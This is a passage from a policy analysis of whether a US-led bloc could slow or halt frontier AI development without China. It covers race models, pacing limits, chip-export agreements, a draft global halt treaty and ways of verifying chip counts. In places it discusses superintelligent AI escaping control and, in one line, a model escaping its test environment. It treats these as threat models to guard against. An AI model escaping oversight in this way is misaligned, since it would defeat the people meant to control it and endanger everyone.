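Other limits on pace would use up the lead too. AI Futures Project has also suggested that companies use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, their newest models would be better than the ones American researchers could use. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is well within the lead, but it would apply to each new frontier model. If every wait delayed progress by its full length, three waits would use up six to nine months.

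Pachocki's idea of a common limit on pretraining loss has a similar problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which companies agree not to train any model with a loss below the limit for at least the next few months. They think this would be useful but worse than other proposals, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would score badly at predicting ordinary text. The limit would also stop pretraining progress at the leading companies instead of slowing it, so an uncovered follower would close the pretraining gap as fast as under a halt.

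### The case that one gap is fatal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the strongest case against leaving any country out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." They expect an AI system much smarter than humans to escape control if developers build it with anything like present methods, and think this could cause human extinction wherever it happened. They also think learning to build one safely could take decades.

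Under those assumptions, a lead of a few months is of almost no use. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a joint halt by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it on other countries. Their draft agreement would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At 40% of their peak rate, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

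This argument depends on how long the safety work takes, and it does not require Chinese developers to be unusually careless or hostile. If researchers needed 20 years, a 16-month delay would achieve little, but if they needed one more year, the American lead might be enough. The choice between a bloc halt and a global one therefore depends more on how hard the safety problem is than on anything about China.

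In race models, an uncovered rival can also make covered developers less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much teams mind losing, which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

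When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and so accepts an even chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to take enough risk to overtake it.

Suppose four American teams and one Chinese team race with maximum enmity, and capability varies over the same range as safety. The average chance of disaster is then n/(n + 1) for n teams, or 83% for five. If a bloc regime merged the American teams into one, leaving two teams, the chance would fall to 67%. Merging those two would eliminate the remaining risk, which is four-fifths of the original, because a single team has no reason to neglect safety.

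In the same model, the last rival is harmless if the leader's lead is at least as large as the enmity, because the leader then takes every precaution. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk from 67% to 42%. The model is very simple, in that the teams choose their level of safety once and only the winner can cause a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The results depend on how great that risk is:

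- If it is low, neither firm keeps to a safe pace.
- If it is intermediate, each firm will pace if it expects the other to join in, but will race against a rival that is sure to race.
- If it is high, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In an example with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down until its racing rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. One rival determined to race is therefore enough to stop a profit-seeking leader from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits. A government that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of risk.

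### Watching, speeding up and sharing

Supporters of a bloc regime reply that the leaders can monitor a follower by tracking its chips and testing its published models. Fudenberg and Koh find that timely information matters most when the risk is intermediate. At that level, firms can sustain a safe pace only if new abilities become visible quickly, because otherwise a firm can gain by racing in secret. This is a problem for a bloc regime because Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private.

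Better information can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they discover that they are close. Watching China would therefore help the bloc avoid racing while its lead was large, but could alarm it into racing when the lead was small.

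The bloc can speed up again if the follower gets too close. This addresses the fear of losing to China but does little about the fear of losing control. The bloc would be racing with more capable models than it has now, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. AI Futures Project itself considers time most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and better models can help with safety research. It warns that a constant cap on research compute gains most of its time at lower levels of capability. A bloc that expects to delay by only a year in total therefore has reason to save much of that year for later, provided it can protect its models from theft until then.

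The most promising reply is that the bloc can share what it learns about safety. Once one developer discovers a method for keeping a model under control, every developer can use it. AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the safety research they do with their reserved compute. A Chinese developer that reached a dangerous level a year later could then use the methods published during that year. Sharing might also reduce enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. But if companies had to publish everything, they would avoid testing safety methods on their best models when that meant revealing how the models worked.

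The polio vaccine also shows the limits of this reply. One country's research produced the vaccine, but eradicating the disease requires vaccination everywhere. Likewise, published safety methods protect nobody from a developer that doesn't use them. A cheap method that makes models more reliable would probably spread without any agreement, since companies want reliable products. One that made training slower or more expensive would appeal least to a developer trying to catch up.

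China might also be careful because the bloc was. Participants in the race experiment based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices. In Hirshleifer's analysis, people are also less tempted to leave the work to others when the result depends on the weakest participant, because nobody else can make up for what they fail to do. This would encourage China to be careful only if Beijing believed that a Chinese accident could be as disastrous as an American one.

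### The answer for each kind of regime

Reporting and testing duties are useful even without China, because they prevent accidents at the developers they cover and reduce the lead only slightly. Without China, governments know less about Chinese models, and the duties cannot stop criminals from misusing models that Chinese developers release. Those are good reasons to want China to join later, but if the bloc waited for China, it would give up benefits it can have now.

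Without China, limits on pace can only be temporary. A lead of four to eight months allows an equal delay if Chinese developers copy nothing, and a delay of eight to 16 months if half their progress comes from copying. The bloc can rely on that delay only if it prevents theft and notices quickly when a Chinese developer gains on it. By the time the delay runs out, the bloc needs either safety methods that Chinese developers will use or an agreement with China. Otherwise, it will have to speed up again.

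To last more than about six months to a year, a halt must include China from the start and other countries within perhaps two years after that. The bloc could still stop on its own for a few weeks or months in an emergency. AI Futures Project proposes such a pause as a stopgap until rules that let companies resume training are ready.

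## What it would take to bring Chinese compute in

A lasting halt needs China's agreement, and so does any limit on pace that outlives the American lead. The best thing the US-aligned bloc can offer in return is access to chips. Because China makes few AI chips, it has a lot to gain from permission to buy better ones, which gives the bloc leverage. But the shortage also holds Chinese developers back, so the bloc loses less by leaving China out and has less reason to bargain. As Chinese factories improve, the bloc will have more reason to bargain, but chips will be a weaker offer.

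That is an argument for bargaining early, although the bloc's leverage will probably grow before it shrinks. If the bloc offered China 5% of Nvidia's yearly output in return for joining, the offer would come to about 1.15 million H100e in 2026 on Epoch AI's forecasts, or 1.3 times what Huawei makes. In 2028 it would be 5 million, two to five times Huawei's output, depending on how many chips Huawei builds with slower memory. If Nvidia's output then doubled by 2030 and Chinese memory production grew as fast as in Epoch's optimistic case, the offer would be 10 million, less than Huawei's 12 to 18 million, and Beijing could manage without it.

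The offer is also worth less if China can get the chips in other ways. Washington has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China since January 2026 as a matter of trade policy, not in exchange for safety rules. Smuggling and rentals meet some of the remaining demand. Closing these routes first would strengthen the bloc's bargaining position, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicion that safety is a pretext for holding China back.

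Critics reply that withholding chips, or attaching conditions to them, speeds up the growth in Chinese chip output that would make the offer of foreign chips worthless. Chinese companies that can't rely on foreign suppliers buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse, and the revenue pays for better factories. This effect is probably small in the short run, because the supply of memory, rather than demand, limits Huawei's output, but a guaranteed market could matter a great deal over five or ten years. Even if China joined the regime and accepted foreign chips on conditions, it would still want its own factories in case the sellers changed the conditions.

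### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to chips a reward for regulation. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members restrict nuclear exports if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has not found the receiving state compliant with its safeguards. A similar agency for AI would set standards for frontier developers and check that member states enforced them. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not certified. To qualify, a state would have to regulate its developers to the agency's standards and keep track of its chips. A state that failed could qualify later by changing its practices.

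Belfield expects the chip-producing states to support the agreement out of self-interest. Without it, a country could become a "compute haven", using weak rules to attract AI companies as a tax haven uses low taxes to attract money. States with strict rules would lose business to the haven and still be exposed to the unsafe models built there, so they would have little reason to sell it chips. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part. Belfield also argues that states can't defeat the agreement by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date so quickly that a state cut off from new ones soon falls behind.

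The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

- Producers and large buyers report every transfer of advanced chips to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
- Each chip gets a record of who is responsible for it, and auditors check a random sample. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is liable.
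- Manufacturers build controls into new chips. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which shows roughly where it is. Another makes the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a new digital certificate.
- Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The certificates would make it hard to persuade Beijing to accept the chips. A Chinese developer that filled its data centers with these chips would need foreign governments' continued approval to keep them running.

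Belfield's central assumption is that more capable models will keep requiring much more compute. He projects that a frontier training run could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and need tens of millions of H100s, leaving regulators only five to ten companies to watch. He accepts that the proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers got better at training across several sites. Both have since happened to some degree, so the agreement would be better at keeping a non-member behind the frontier than at stopping it from reaching a fixed dangerous capability.

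Belfield also admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and efforts to build chips at home. But Belfield argues that export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling was small, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Smuggling no longer looks small, since smuggled chips made up about 16% of Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's April 2026 count. The agreement could also cause resentment because, like the NPT, it would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Belfield thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could object.

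Belfield answers the charge that the agreement would antagonize China by arguing that export controls shut China out, whereas the agreement offers it a way to regain access. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because China can already buy some H200s without certified oversight, so Beijing could see the agreement as a new demand.

Belfield doesn't expect China to join the agency soon, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The agreement would therefore begin with a bloc of states and a procedure for others to join. It would have most influence over states that import all their advanced chips and least over China, which designs about a third of its own compute. The agreement might also come too late. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections, and an AI agency founded in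 2027 that took as long would not have one until 2040.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

The draft agreement for a worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would include China from the start. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections and adjusts the limits. Other states would join the agreement and might later join the council. China would therefore help write the rules instead of applying to join a regime founded by its rival. If Salib is right that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, this is a large advantage over Belfield's design. The drawback, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that the United States would give up its lead.

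The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer hands over its code and data for review, uses only approved methods and waits for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
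| Further training of existing models, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but they may be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

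Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100e and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. A large data center could stay where it was if inspectors could monitor it. Members would give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer two weeks in advance. Scher and colleagues also suggest a slower version that starts with sites of more than 100,000 H100e and works down, which would give inspectors time to build their skills.

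States that stayed out would get no AI chips and no machines for making them. They could still rent monitored chips in member states, though the members might end that too. If an outsider appeared to be developing superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and visa bans, and could go on to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked after leaving.

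Joining would give China easier access to foreign chips, since sales between members would normally go ahead. Sales of chipmaking machines, however, would need the council's consensus, and therefore American consent. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up its factories and then withdraw. The consensus rule is a reasonable precaution, but it would leave China dependent on imported chips for as long as the United States chose, and China would probably fight hard over it.

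Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They argue that it would appear if leaders came to believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Belfield's agreement requires less conviction, because a state might accept inspections just to get chips.

### Counting chips that no foreign company sold

Either design requires knowing how many AI chips China has made, which can't be determined from export records. Investigators can trace an Nvidia chip starting from the seller's books. But Chinese companies designed, made and sold most of Huawei's recent chips, and no foreign firm counted them. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. If the 600,000 chips in dispute were all 910Cs, they would have more than five times the computing power of the Horinger data center.

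Inspectors would therefore have to start in the factories. Scher and Thiergart say this is feasible because fewer than twenty plants in the world make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose extending the monitoring to memory, packaging, testing and assembly, and stopping production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor.

Monitoring several stages lets inspectors check one count against another. Each Huawei 950DT uses four memory stacks, so 960,000 working stacks are enough for 240,000 chips. Inspectors would need an explanation if only 150,000 were declared. But the 950PR doesn't use this kind of memory, so they would also have to count processor dies at SMIC.

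Poor yields also give manufacturers a way to hide output. Suppose CXMT reported that 25% of its memory stacks worked when the true figure was 30%. It could then hide one working stack in six. If it declared 960,000 working stacks, the hidden ones would be enough for 48,000 chips, or about 24,000 H100e, which could complete a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. The draft agreement treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify that the owner has destroyed them. In China, that rule would also have to cover rejected memory stacks and processor dies.

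Production counts are not a reliable guide to the chips China already has. To verify those chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs no new technology. Governments declare their data centers and the chips in them, inspectors visit and check a random sample, and cameras monitor for removals. If 5% of the chips at a declared site are missing, checking 60 serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. But sampling can't find undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find.

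Huawei's sales records would help here, and so would informants, who could get asylum under the draft agreement. Owners of smuggled chips would be less forthcoming, since they have spent years concealing how they got them. They would presumably want a promise that they wouldn't lose the chips by declaring them.

The draft also allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't reveal what was in the building, though both governments would keep spying on each other anyway.

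Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that the chip time not accounted for is too short for a forbidden run. How hard this is depends on the limit. Ten thousand H100s provide 24 million chip-hours in a hundred days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors enforcing the draft's ban would have to account for more than 97% of the site's time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost three times as many chip-hours as the site has in that period, so inspectors could rule it out by counting the chips.

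Controls built into chips could eventually replace some of this access. Belfield's plan relies on the fact that members of the agreement make all the chips it covers and can order manufacturers to include such controls. Nobody outside China can order Huawei to do this. Inspectors could instead add a secure processor to existing chips and seal both in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Each government would also need confidence that the other had not built a secret way around the device.

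### Where the two governments stand

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. None of these reported commitments involves counting chips or limiting training runs.

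China has officially opposed slowing down AI development. In September, its foreign ministry responded to the American executives that China saw no reason to pause and would continue open and inclusive development of AI for everyone's benefit, according to *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

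State media give a better idea of what Beijing might want in return for cooperation. Qi quotes experts who call for coordination among the major economies and for open, inclusive governance, and who warn that zero-sum thinking could split the global supply chain for AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also in the Global Times, reports the view that the winner of a race would face the same AI risks as the loser, so the major powers should share responsibility. The experts name no specific concession, but their concern about supply chains suggests that Beijing would want easier access to chips. Their complaints about containment suggest that it would reject a regime the bloc had designed without China.

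*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report on a December 2 forum in Hong Kong, where some of China's senior AI advisers explained their objections. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published essays disclosing that their companies had slowed some of their work. Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, answered that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it over "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace rather than a handful of company chiefs.

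Their objections to a slowdown leave room for other rules. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are close to the systems that worry Amodei. A regulator could identify such systems only by testing. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety requirements. That standard is demanding, since regulators must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, also reports that the experts support safety measures and global cooperation. The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it.

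These men advise the government but do not speak for it, though their position fits what the two governments have done since September. On present evidence, China might accept duties to test models and report incidents, but a shared limit on pace is a long way off.

### Arrangements short of a treaty

The easiest arrangement to reach is parallel national rules. Each government would require its own developers to test and report, using similar thresholds, and neither would inspect the other. Belfield notes that Chinese scholars have already drafted an AI law with a compute threshold. An international body could add some assurance by certifying national regulators instead of companies. Belfield discusses an earlier proposal for such a body, modeled partly on the UN's civil aviation agency. It would fit Gong's comparison and keep foreign inspectors out of most Chinese data centers. A certificate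 would show that China had a working regulator, but it would not reveal a training run that the regulator had agreed to hide. Parallel rules therefore suit reporting and testing duties much better than limits on the pace of development.

Incident sharing requires even less trust. If an American model escaped its test environment by a method that would also work in a Chinese laboratory, a warning would help both countries without revealing how either trained its models. Sharing would be less reliable for the worst incidents, because a government that reports one also reveals what its models can do. Xue's warning applies here too, since a government can't report incidents that its companies haven't noticed.

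Scher and colleagues show how such exchanges could lead to a stronger agreement. Their sequence starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The governments would then give each other notice of large training runs and confidential annual lists of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware each one used, and the location and capacity of their data centers. They would test verification methods before accepting any limits. Even if the process went no further than the first annual list, American analysts could compare China's figure for a site such as Horinger with their own estimates from satellite images and learn how far to trust both.

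Governments could exchange test results in the same way, but they would need to know that the model tested was the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a sealed area of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. They doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a state.

The bloc could also act alone by adding a clause that changes its own rules as Chinese capability changes. For example, a limit on pace might lapse when the American lead fell to four months. The trigger would need a margin for late information. At half speed, with no copying and information three months old, the bloc would see a lead of four months when the true lead was two and a half. To keep a four-month lead, it would have to set the trigger at five and a half months.

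A clause like this gives Beijing some control over American safety rules. Chinese developers could end the bloc's restraint by releasing a strong model, or prolong it by keeping their best models private. The clause also removes the limit at a bad time, when two closely matched rivals have the most capable models yet. The damage would be smaller if only the limit on pace lapsed, while testing, reporting and security duties stayed in force or became stricter. The bloc would also have to act quickly, whether loosening or tightening the limit. It could copy a rule in the draft agreement that lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but ends the change after thirty days unless the council approves it.

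The clause could also reward Chinese restraint. The bloc might promise to tighten its own limit on pace if China accepted the same limit and let inspectors into its largest data centers. Beijing would get a slower American competitor in return for slowing down itself. Unlike an offer of chips, this would stay valuable after Chinese factories caught up.
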